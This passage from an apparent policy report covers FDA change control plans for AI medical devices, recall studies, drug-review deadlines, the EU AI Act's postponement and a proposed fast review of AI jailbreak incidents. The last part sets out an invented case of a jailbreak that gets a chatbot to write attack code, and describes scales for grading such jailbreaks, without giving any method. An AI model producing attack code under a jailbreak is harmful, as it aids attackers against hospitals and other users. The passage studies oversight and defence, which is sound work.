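The FDA's review gate was built for products that stay the same, but makers may want to retrain machine learning software every few months. A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application and another wait. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes foreseeable changes in its original application and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without applying again.

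The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Makers can use a plan on all three routes, and the guidance includes a flowchart for working out when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan contains the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

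Suppose a company sells a tool that analyzes chest X-rays and moves those with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. The FDA cleared it for two makes of scanner, and the company expects its customers to start buying a third. Its plan might read as follows.

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain up to twice a year on new X-rays, including some from the third make of scanner |
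| Method | Keep the test images apart from the training images. Release a new version only if, on every make of scanner, it finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy ones |
| Impact assessment | Training on the new scanner could make the tool worse on the old ones, so the company tests each make separately |

In March the company retrains the tool. The new version finds 94% of collapsed lungs on the old scanners and 92% on the new one, so the company releases it, updates the label and files the results. In September another version reaches 95% on the new scanner but only 88% on one of the old ones, so the company cannot release it and hospitals keep the March version. The next year the company wants to offer the tool for newborns. The plan does not cover them, so that change needs a new application.

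The FDA finishes its review before the new version exists, so the only remaining wait is the time the company needs to run its test. The company also knows the pass mark in advance. Anthropic and the Commerce Department, by contrast, had to work out how much resistance to jailbreaks was enough while Fable 5 was offline.

A plan's usefulness is limited by its pass mark. If a plan requires a tool to find 90% of collapsed lungs, and the tool finds 92% in a test set of 500 X-rays that show one, the margin of error is plus or minus about 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 90%. A stricter plan would require the whole margin to lie above 90%, which would take at least 700 such X-rays at the same score. A company that chooses its own test set has some reason to prefer the looser wording, so the FDA's reviewer has to notice which wording the plan uses.

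The FDA's guidance from early 2026 covers related topics. Its *Devices Guidances* list includes a January document on clinical decision support software, which advises doctors, and February documents on cybersecurity and on the software that manufacturers use in production and quality control. The January document is the most relevant to safety gates, because some programs that advise doctors fall outside the legal definition of a device and so need neither clearance nor a plan for changes.

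### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

The most quoted result is that 43.4% of the recalls came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure is a share of recalls, and only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues counted a recall once for every device it covered, and a few devices had many recalls, so a few products weigh heavily in the 43.4%.

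The link between recalls and missing tests is the more useful finding for anyone designing a gate. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. If 4% of validated devices were recalled, odds 2.8 times as high would mean that about 10% of the others were. Companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of a recall that private ones had. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors press listed companies to launch early. These companies may also sell more devices, which gives more users the chance to notice a fault.

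Ren, Zheng and colleagues (June 2026) re-examined the question in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, using a method that also accounts for when each recall occurred. Their paper is newer, but their data end three months earlier.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
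| Data end | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Timing | 43.4% of recalls within 12 months | Half of recalled devices within 458 days |
| Clinical testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without it | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

The two samples overlap almost completely, so the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier one. It also finds a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. The threefold gap between 7.8% and 2.6% does not account for other differences between devices, including whether they contain hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjusting for this and other features, the model estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The ranges around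 these estimates, roughly 2% to 17% and 1% to 13%, overlap almost entirely.

Having a clinical study is also a weak standard of evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier analysis of the same 903 devices, found that 13 of the recalled devices had a clinical study, but only four of those came with any details of the study's design.

Ren and colleagues also looked at the problems that users and makers had reported. Misuse, or use in a way the maker had not expected, stood out, and makers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such a report. A change control plan would not catch these problems, because the hospital may be using the software the FDA approved, unchanged, on different patients or for a different purpose. But the analysis recorded only whether a problem had ever been reported, and the recall itself may have prompted some of the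 reports.

Ren and colleagues searched two databases, one of American incident reports and one of safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither, so anyone relying on the databases would have missed about half of the recalls, even though someone had found the faults.

Recalls can also stay open for a long time. At the end of Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recalls were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. The researchers propose time-limited clearances that would lapse, taking the device off the market, unless the maker produced confirming data. This would give makers a reason to produce the data quickly, but hospitals would lose a sound device they depended on if its maker was late.

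### The price of going first

A company that brings out the first device of its kind has no earlier application to copy. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) measured how much longer such a company waits for approval. According to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), the data covered 847 premarket approvals of high-risk devices between 1977 and 2007, across 249 product codes (the FDA's device categories).

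The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the second. Stern estimates that such a delay costs 7% or more of the total expense of bringing a new device to market.

The delay could come from reviewers needing time to understand an unfamiliar technology, or from regulatory uncertainty about what an application should contain and how to judge the results. More scientists would help reviewers understand the technology, but resolving the regulatory uncertainty would require written rules.

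Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, help distinguish between explanations for the delays. The FDA first approved one in 1983. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* explains that the agency gave some modified models a new product code from 1998. These models still faced the delay that comes with a new category, although reviewers had years of experience with the technology. Stern concluded that there was "something more administrative in the delays", as quoted in The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy*.

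Stern then looked at approval times after the FDA published guidance on what an application for a type of device should contain and how the agency would evaluate it. Across nine types, later applicants' approval times fell by 6.1 months, or about 40%, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The drop was 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, which hold an artery open and release a drug, and 2.8 months for heart valves. A device's novelty had little to do with how long its review took.

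Some of the 6.1 months in the guidance result may reflect experience that reviewers would have gained anyway. The FDA did not choose at random when to publish guidance, and it can write good guidance only once it has seen enough applications to know what to ask. The defibrillators suggest that experience is not the full explanation, since the FDA had plenty of experience with them and the delay remained. Stern's data also include only devices that the FDA approved, so they cannot show how many companies gave up.

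Small companies seem to have avoided going first. They made up 7% to 17% of the pioneers in Stern's device categories, compared with 36% to 55% in the pharmaceutical industry, where earlier studies had found that pioneers get faster reviews. Letting a larger rival go first can be sensible for a firm with little money, as the theory of investment under uncertainty predicts. Small AI developers who have not seen the criteria for the 30-day review of frontier models are in a similar position, except that they will not be able to learn from a rival's application.

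### Do deadlines make reviewers careless?

Congress tried a more direct way to speed up drug reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide most applications by a set date. The target is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and 10 from 1997. No law requires the FDA to meet these targets, but missing too many would put its fee income at risk. NHTSA usually misses its time targets and has no similar income at risk.

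The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. User fees also paid for more reviewers, so the drop can't be attributed to the deadlines alone.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, showed that review deadlines changed when the FDA decides on drugs. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed show no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, so the deadline very likely caused it.

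It is much more doubtful that the rush harmed patients. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. Of these, 14% later had a severe safety problem (a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or withdrawal from the market), compared with 3% of other drugs.

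The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. In July Carpenter published a correction, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

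The corrected gap is still large, but it is based on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Moving four of the 13 to the other group would narrow it to about 11% against 7%, so the dispute over dates matters a great deal. Carpenter placed 28% of the drugs near a deadline, while Throckmorton spoke of the vast majority, so the two sides evidently sorted approvals differently.

The 2012 paper covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease each treats, among other things. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the problems arise at the end of the review, when staff settle the label's wording and the plans for managing risks.

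Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to still be under review when the deadline arrives, and this could explain the link. Carpenter and colleagues partly address this by comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with ones the FDA approved after a similar length of review before deadlines existed. They report that the link holds.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagree in *Time Enough for Safety*. They write that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables, which are other factors that could explain the link. After correcting the data and including those factors, they find that the relationship is "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli is an FDA economist who had also written to the journal about the 2008 study, so the agency's own staff were defending its record. That is a reason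 to check their work, and there is also reason to check Carpenter's, which had already needed one correction.

There is evidence that deadlines make decisions pile up, but it is unclear whether those decisions are worse. Carpenter and colleagues concede that even if they are, deadlines may bring a net benefit because patients get useful drugs sooner. A less drastic remedy than dropping the deadline would be to reserve the last weeks for the label and the risk plan, and to let reviewers extend the deadline, with written reasons, when those are not ready.

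Research on medical devices suggests that lighter review does not always reduce safety. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA loosened its review of established device types. More and better new products appeared, procedure prices fell, and severe adverse events did not increase. Rogers attributes this to industry standards and the threat of lawsuits, which replaced some of the review. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American rules with the looser European ones. They estimated that the American level of testing was about right and that Europe would gain from more testing, but that better monitoring after release could improve on both systems. Neither result helps much with AI used in new ways, where there are no settled standards and courts have decided few cases.

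### Software that changes every week

Most of this evidence concerns products that change rarely. A hospital that installs an update every week will have used 65 versions of a tool by day 458, when half of the recalls studied by Ren and colleagues had occurred. Unless the hospital records which version analyzed each image, nobody will be able to tell which patients a fault affected or when it began.

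A change control plan can in principle handle weekly updates, since a computer can run the test overnight. But frequent testing weakens the test. Suppose the X-ray tool must find at least 90% of 500 collapsed lungs, and a retrained version's true detection rate is only 88%. That version has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. If a company tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. The plan would have to limit the number of attempts, or require new test images and a record of every failure.

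Small losses can also add up. If each weekly update is allowed to be a tenth of a percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by five points in a year without any single update failing. The 510(k) chain has the same weakness over decades. The remedy is to compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

Planning changes in advance is harder for general-purpose models. A device that detects collapsed lungs has one task with a right answer, so the company can list the changes it expects to make. A chatbot has no fixed list of tasks, and an update that makes it better at writing code may change its medical advice in ways that nobody thought to test. Plans of this kind suit the parts of such a system that do one measurable job, such as a safety classifier. A developer and a regulator could agree beforehand on how many attacks the classifier must block and how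 many harmless requests it may refuse, and the developer could then tighten it on the day someone reported a jailbreak.

Stern's finding probably applies best to AI, because uncertainty about what to submit has little to do with the technology. However, the FDA wrote its guidance for stents and heart valves, which change slowly. Guidance tied to one generation of AI models would be out of date within months, so an agency would do better to specify how developers should measure a risk and report the results than to name current models or tests.

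A hurried decision also does less harm with software than with a drug if the maker keeps the previous version. A drug company that learns of a side effect has to reach doctors and patients one by one, whereas a software company can restore the earlier version in minutes. That makes a short deadline easier to defend for an update than for a drug, as long as the harm can be undone. Somebody also has to notice the fault, and for half of the recalled AI devices the public databases held no sign of one.

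## The EU AI Act: postponed duties and prolonged uncertainty

Stern found that written guidance from the FDA shortened later device reviews by about six months. The European Union adopted its AI duties in 2024 and left standards bodies to work out the technical detail afterwards, but they did not finish in time. A law postponing the first duties for high-risk systems came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply.

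### What high-risk systems have to meet

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems. Most of these are used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. The rest are products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or safety components of such products, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

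The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk system. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* lists the main duties as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. A company selling a CV-sorting tool would have to assess how the tool could harm applicants, check its training data for bias, keep logs, and let a recruiter overrule the ranking. Before selling it, the company would also need a conformity assessment, which is the Act's safety gate. Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside body to do the assessment, and companies selling the others assess their own systems.

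These duties are broad. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but sets no figure, so a company can read it and still not know whether its tool would pass.

### Why the standards came late

Harmonised standards are meant to spell out the Act's requirements in detail. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Companies may comply in other ways, but then have to show themselves that they meet the requirement.

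In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They had to start before lawmakers had agreed the Act's final text, which appeared in July 2024, and they missed the deadline. The Commission renewed the request in June 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a standards committee timeline in a Council of the European Union document gives August 2026. The later date is more likely, since the earlier one would have allowed only two months, but the bodies missed both.

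The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay in the standards to their complexity, the limited resources of CEN and CENELEC, and the need for consensus in a large committee. In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up the work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports objections that a smaller drafting group weakens consensus, and says that some of the drafters expected the faster process to do serious harm.

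The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*). It deals with how a company organises its work, so it does not set a limit on bias in a CV tool. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October, 73 days after the Annex III duties were originally due to start. The other standards were still in development that month.

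IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the Commission was also late in explaining which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published draft guidance on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July. Sixteen arbitration institutions then warned that the draft might put duties on the wrong parties, because it did not make clear whether the institution or the arbitrators would be responsible for AI used in a case. In mid-November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft.

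### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a law proposed on 19 November to amend the AI Act, would have made the start of the high-risk duties depend on the standards. Once the Commission had confirmed that enough standards or other tools existed, Annex III systems would have had six months to comply and Annex I systems twelve. If it never confirmed this, the duties would have started anyway, in December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems.

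Business groups disagreed about that link. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the small-business association SME United considered it necessary, while the technology lobby CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. CADE Project's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* described the conditional start as a "moving target" because the Commission could bring the duties forward at six months' notice.

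Lawmakers chose fixed dates. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

| Duty | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
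| Ban on "nudification" tools and AI-made child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The duties begin on fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

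The law also narrows some duties. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure could endanger people or property, and AI in machinery moves to separate rules. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that the EU only gave itself more time.

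### Systems already on the market

The new dates also determine which systems are exempt from the high-risk duties. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market before the duties begin, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one copy before the duties begin can go on selling identical copies for years.

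The European Commission's *Recital 177* cites legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who use the systems as the reasons. It also equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that a company did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This approach resembles the FDA's change control plans, but an older AI system never had a conformity assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to compare new ones with.

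The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The AI Act*, which was written for the original dates, interprets the test as covering changes to a system's logic, choice of algorithm or key design decisions. On that interpretation, if the CV tool was on sale before 2 December 2027, its maker's position after that date would probably be as follows.

| What the company does | Does it have to comply? |
|---|---|
| Sells the unchanged version to a new customer | No |
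| Corrects a spelling mistake on a menu | No |
| Retrains the same model on newer CVs | Unclear |
| Replaces the model with a large language model | Almost certainly |
| Offers an unchanged version designed for public authorities | Yes, by 2 August 2030 |

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, which will matter most for retraining, because many systems change in that way.

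If the unchanged CV tool is later found to rank women below equally qualified men, a regulator cannot fault it for failing the high-risk requirements, because it is exempt from them. Data protection law, discrimination law and the Act's bans still apply. The Act also has a procedure for dealing with risky systems already in use, but on a literal reading of Article 111(2) it is doubtful whether the procedure covers exempt systems.

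Worse, the exemption can discourage repairs. A thorough fix for the bias might require a redesign, which would trigger every high-risk duty at once, while a company that leaves the fault alone or works around it keeps its exemption. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises companies to document a system's design before the cut-off and control changes afterwards. This is sensible for any one client, but if many companies do it, old designs will stay in use longer.

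Hogan Lovells points out that EU product law usually sets a final date after which nobody may sell non-compliant goods. The Act does this for general-purpose models, and even those released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. It sets no such date for private companies' high-risk systems. Public authorities' high-risk systems have until August 2030, so a welfare agency that starts using a tool like Robodebt in 2027 could run it until then without meeting the high-risk requirements.

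The postponement widened the exemption for systems launched before a cut-off date. That date was originally 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, including those in products. It is now 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Any system launched in the extra 16 or 24 months can stay exempt indefinitely if its design does not change. For systems in products, the cut-off moved by two years, although the duties moved by only one.

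### Why uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile

A company that does not know how strict the rules will be may hold back a product even if it expects to profit from it. Economists explain this with the theory of investment under uncertainty, which treats the chance to invest as an option that the company uses up when it commits.

Suppose launching a product costs 100, which the company cannot recover. The product returns 160 if the standards turn out mild and 60 if they turn out strict. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the company will know in a year which one occurred. For simplicity, the returns count at their full value at launch, and the company discounts money by 10% a year.

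| | Mild standards | Strict standards | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | Gain 60 | Lose 40 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | Gain 60, worth 54.5 today | Do not launch, lose nothing | 27.3 |

Launching now has an expected gain of 10, but waiting is worth almost three times as much because it avoids the loss. The company therefore waits, and customers go without the product for at least a year. If the answer takes two years, waiting is still worth 24.8, so the company would still wait, and slow standard-setting would only keep the product off the market for longer.

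In deciding whether to launch now or wait, the size of the possible loss matters much more than the size of the possible gain. If the return under strict standards stayed at 60, the return under mild ones would have to rise from 160 to 540 for launching now to be as good as waiting. Raising the return under strict standards from 60 to about 95 would have the same effect. Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called this the "bad news principle" in 1983. It suggests that a regulator who wants companies to go ahead should start by ruling out the worst outcomes, for instance by promising not to demand a complete redesign of products that met the draft standard.

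Competition weakens the case for waiting. If a rival would take enough of the market during the year to bring the return under mild standards below 122, the company should launch now. The theory applies best to companies with few close competitors, and to costs they cannot recover. Spending on rented computers, or on staff who can move to another project, gives little reason to wait.

The Digital Omnibus changes this calculation in two ways. Suppose the product earns its revenue evenly over five years, at 32 a year under mild rules and 12 under strict ones. First, sixteen months without any duties raise the return in the strict case from 60 to about 87, and the expected gain from launching now from 10 to 23. That is still less than 27, so the company waits. Second, if the company launches before the cut-off and can leave the design alone for five years, the exemption lets it earn 160 whether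 the standards turn out mild or strict. It is then certain to gain 60, so it should launch as soon as possible.

In this example, the product reaches the market with the exemption but not with the postponement alone. Whether that is good depends on why complying with the strict rules would have cost so much. If the cost came from needless paperwork, the public gains a useful product. But if the product would be unprofitable only because its maker had to remove serious bias, the exemption brings to market a harmful system that the gate would have stopped.

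### What the surveys measure

Several German business surveys about the Act mostly measure how heavy a burden companies expect it to be, rather than how uncertain they are about its requirements. The industry association Bitkom (2025) found that 56% of companies thought the Act brought German business more disadvantages than advantages. A company could give that answer whether or not it knew what the Act required of it.

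Startups gave similar replies. In AIDAQ's *Startups are fully committed to artificial intelligence*, 45% expected the Act to restrict their development or use of AI, and 43% saw a disadvantage against competitors from countries such as the United States and China. These replies are also mainly judgements about burden. The figures probably come from Bitkom's survey of 152 technology startups, which would make the margin of error about eight points either way.

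A third Bitkom result is closer to a measure of uncertainty. In Euro Security's *German Bitkom*, 53% of companies named uncertainty over legal hurdles and ambiguities as an obstacle to using AI, more than named any other obstacle. But the question covers every law, including data protection, and companies may also have had clear legal hurdles in mind. The internet industry association eco reports that 43% of companies said reliable legal frameworks strongly influenced their AI investment. This shows that they value certainty, but not how much investment uncertainty has prevented. Respondents to the earlier *Deloitte Survey*, from Deloitte Legal, gave mixed answers on whether the Act would increase or reduce legal certainty.

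None of these surveys asked companies whether they would go ahead if the rules were equally strict but final, so they don't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the regulatory burden. They also record opinions, and Bitkom's members have an interest in lighter rules. Yet according to Munich Startup (2025), the share of German technology startups using AI rose from 49% in 2023 to 82% in 2025, while the EU was adopting the Act. Using AI is easier than selling a high-risk system, though, so some products may still have been held back.

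### Delayed releases and the GDPR

Companies have delayed or withheld AI releases in the EU, though these cases mostly concern laws other than the AI Act. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and to the EU in July, after Ireland's data protection authority had raised questions. In June 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. The features reached European iPhones the following spring, about five months after American ones. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

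These cases are evidence of both uncertainty and burden. Apple would have had to open some features to competitors, which is a burden even when the rule is clear. Companies also have a reason to blame regulators, since customers who miss a product may press for looser rules. None of the three was waiting for the high-risk standards, so we can learn little from the delays about what those standards have cost. The cases do suggest that a large company will usually release a delayed product within months of getting an answer, though a small company may not be able to afford the wait.

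The GDPR is the best-measured European example because it applied to everyone from 25 May 2018, so researchers could compare the periods before and after. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that investment in technology startups fell in Europe relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect.

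Both studies measure the combined effect of burden and uncertainty, though the timing points mainly towards burden. Companies had known the text since 2016, so uncertainty about its content should have had its effect before May 2018. But they did not know how 28 national authorities would enforce it, and that uncertainty was greatest just after that date. Neither study measures how much privacy people gained, and some of the apps that left may have been collecting data they had no right to. Applied to the AI Act, the GDPR results suggest that the start of the duties could itself push small developers out, even with every standard in place, and that postponement would only delay this effect.

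### Was postponement right?

The main argument for postponement is that the standards were missing. Companies that tried to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, then perhaps redo the work if a standard contradicted their guess. Some countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise companies, or the bodies that assess biometric systems and products. Without a common standard, national regulators could also have judged the same CV tool differently. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". Chamber of Progress, a lobby group, argued that officials who had missed their own deadlines should give companies extra time too.

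For another 16 months, people rejected for jobs or loans, who have no part in the negotiations, will lack the protection the Act was meant to provide. Campaigners and the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, but the Commission itself argues on its AI Act page that those laws are not enough for the challenges AI brings.

Nobody has estimated how much harm the delay will allow. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the new timetable to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. In the on/off cost model, the Commission estimated *b*, the daily cost of having the duties in force, but not *h*, the daily harm of not having them, so its estimate is not enough to show that the delay was worthwhile.

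Companies that prepared on time also lost out. If one spent €100,000 on compliance before August 2026 and a competitor spends the same 16 months later, the early company has lost about €13,600 at an interest rate of 10%. A competitor that launches its system before the cut-off and never changes the design significantly is exempt and saves the whole €100,000, which puts the early company at a much larger disadvantage. Companies learn from both cases that waiting for the next postponement saves money, which makes any future deadline less believable.

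Delaying the duties that depended on missing standards was reasonable on balance, but lawmakers could have done it with less damage. They could have left the exemption's cut-off at 2 August 2026, so that systems launched during the delay would have had to comply once the standards arrived. Companies would have objected that they could not design for standards that did not exist, but a further grace period of a year or so would have met that objection. Duties that hardly need a standard, such as keeping logs and technical records, could have started on time. Investigators also need these records to find out when a fault began.

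The rest of the timetable is tight. The standards bodies aim to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin, to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after release. If either is late again, companies will face a fixed deadline without instructions, and lawmakers will come under the same pressure as in 2026.

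## Designing a review that is fast and open to challenge

Much of the delay in the earlier cases came from questions that somebody could have settled beforehand, such as how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough.

Suppose that on a Monday, a researcher tells a government testing centre that a jailbreak makes a popular chatbot write working attack code for one common type of software flaw. Millions of people use the chatbot, including the IT staff of several hospitals. The table shows a possible timetable for the review. Its deadlines suit software that the maker can change overnight, and would need to be longer for a car or a medical device.

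| Step | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A named official takes the case on the day of the report | The clock runs from the report anyway |
| Sorting by severity | Day 2 | The case counts as urgent |
| Interim measure | Day 2 | The developer applies the strictest filter it has ready |
| Evidence and reply | Findings reach the developer by day 3, and the reply is due by day 8 | The reviewer decides on the evidence in hand |
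| Decision with reasons | Day 15 | The interim measure lapses unless a senior official renews it in writing |
| Appeal | Filed within 10 days, decided within another 20 | The appellant can go straight to court |
| Restoration | New test within 3 days of a repair | The system returns with the interim filter in place |

### Starting the review

A review starts late if people see a warning but nobody has to act on it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance which events call for a response and who has the authority to order one. The event might be an accident, a complaint or, as the Robodebt case suggests, a set number of appeals lost for the same reason. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models across the industry.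 If there had been one known place to send reports, officials would not have had to learn of Amazon's finding from the company's chief executive.

A review is open to challenge only if people other than the developer and the regulator can start one. A woman whose photograph someone has altered, or a pensioner with a puzzling debt, who asks for a review should get a dated receipt and, if the reviewer takes no action, a reason. Employees also need protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend something like Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker may pull to stop the production line without fear of punishment.

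A review that accepts outside reports will receive many of them, and jailbreaks are easy to find. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours of testing. The reviewer therefore has to sort the serious reports from the rest.

### Grading a jailbreak

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two as strikingly similar. Both have four measures, with slightly different names. The Forum scores each measure from 0 to 3, and the last column below applies this scoring to the invented jailbreak.

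| Measure | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already get as much from existing tools | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards | 2: it speeds up skilled attackers but falls short of the unrestricted model |
| Breadth | It works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1: it works on many programs, but only for one type of flaw |
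| Ease of weaponisation | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort | 2: it works after a few tries, and the user has to finish the code |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes a great deal of money or special access | Anyone can look it up | 1: the researcher needed three weeks and has not published it |

The total is 6 out of 12. If the researcher posted the method online, discoverability would rise to 3 and the total to 8, although the model had not changed. If a model already on sale wrote the same code, capability gain would fall to 0. Under Anthropic's draft, scoring then stops and the finding counts as informational.

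Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale saves time because reviewers and developers can argue about four narrow questions instead of whether a model is "dangerous". In Anthropic's draft, reviewers may raise the grade set by the total, for instance if no repair is in sight, but may not lower it. A developer who thinks the grade is too high therefore has to contest one of the four scores, and an outside laboratory can check most of these by running tests.

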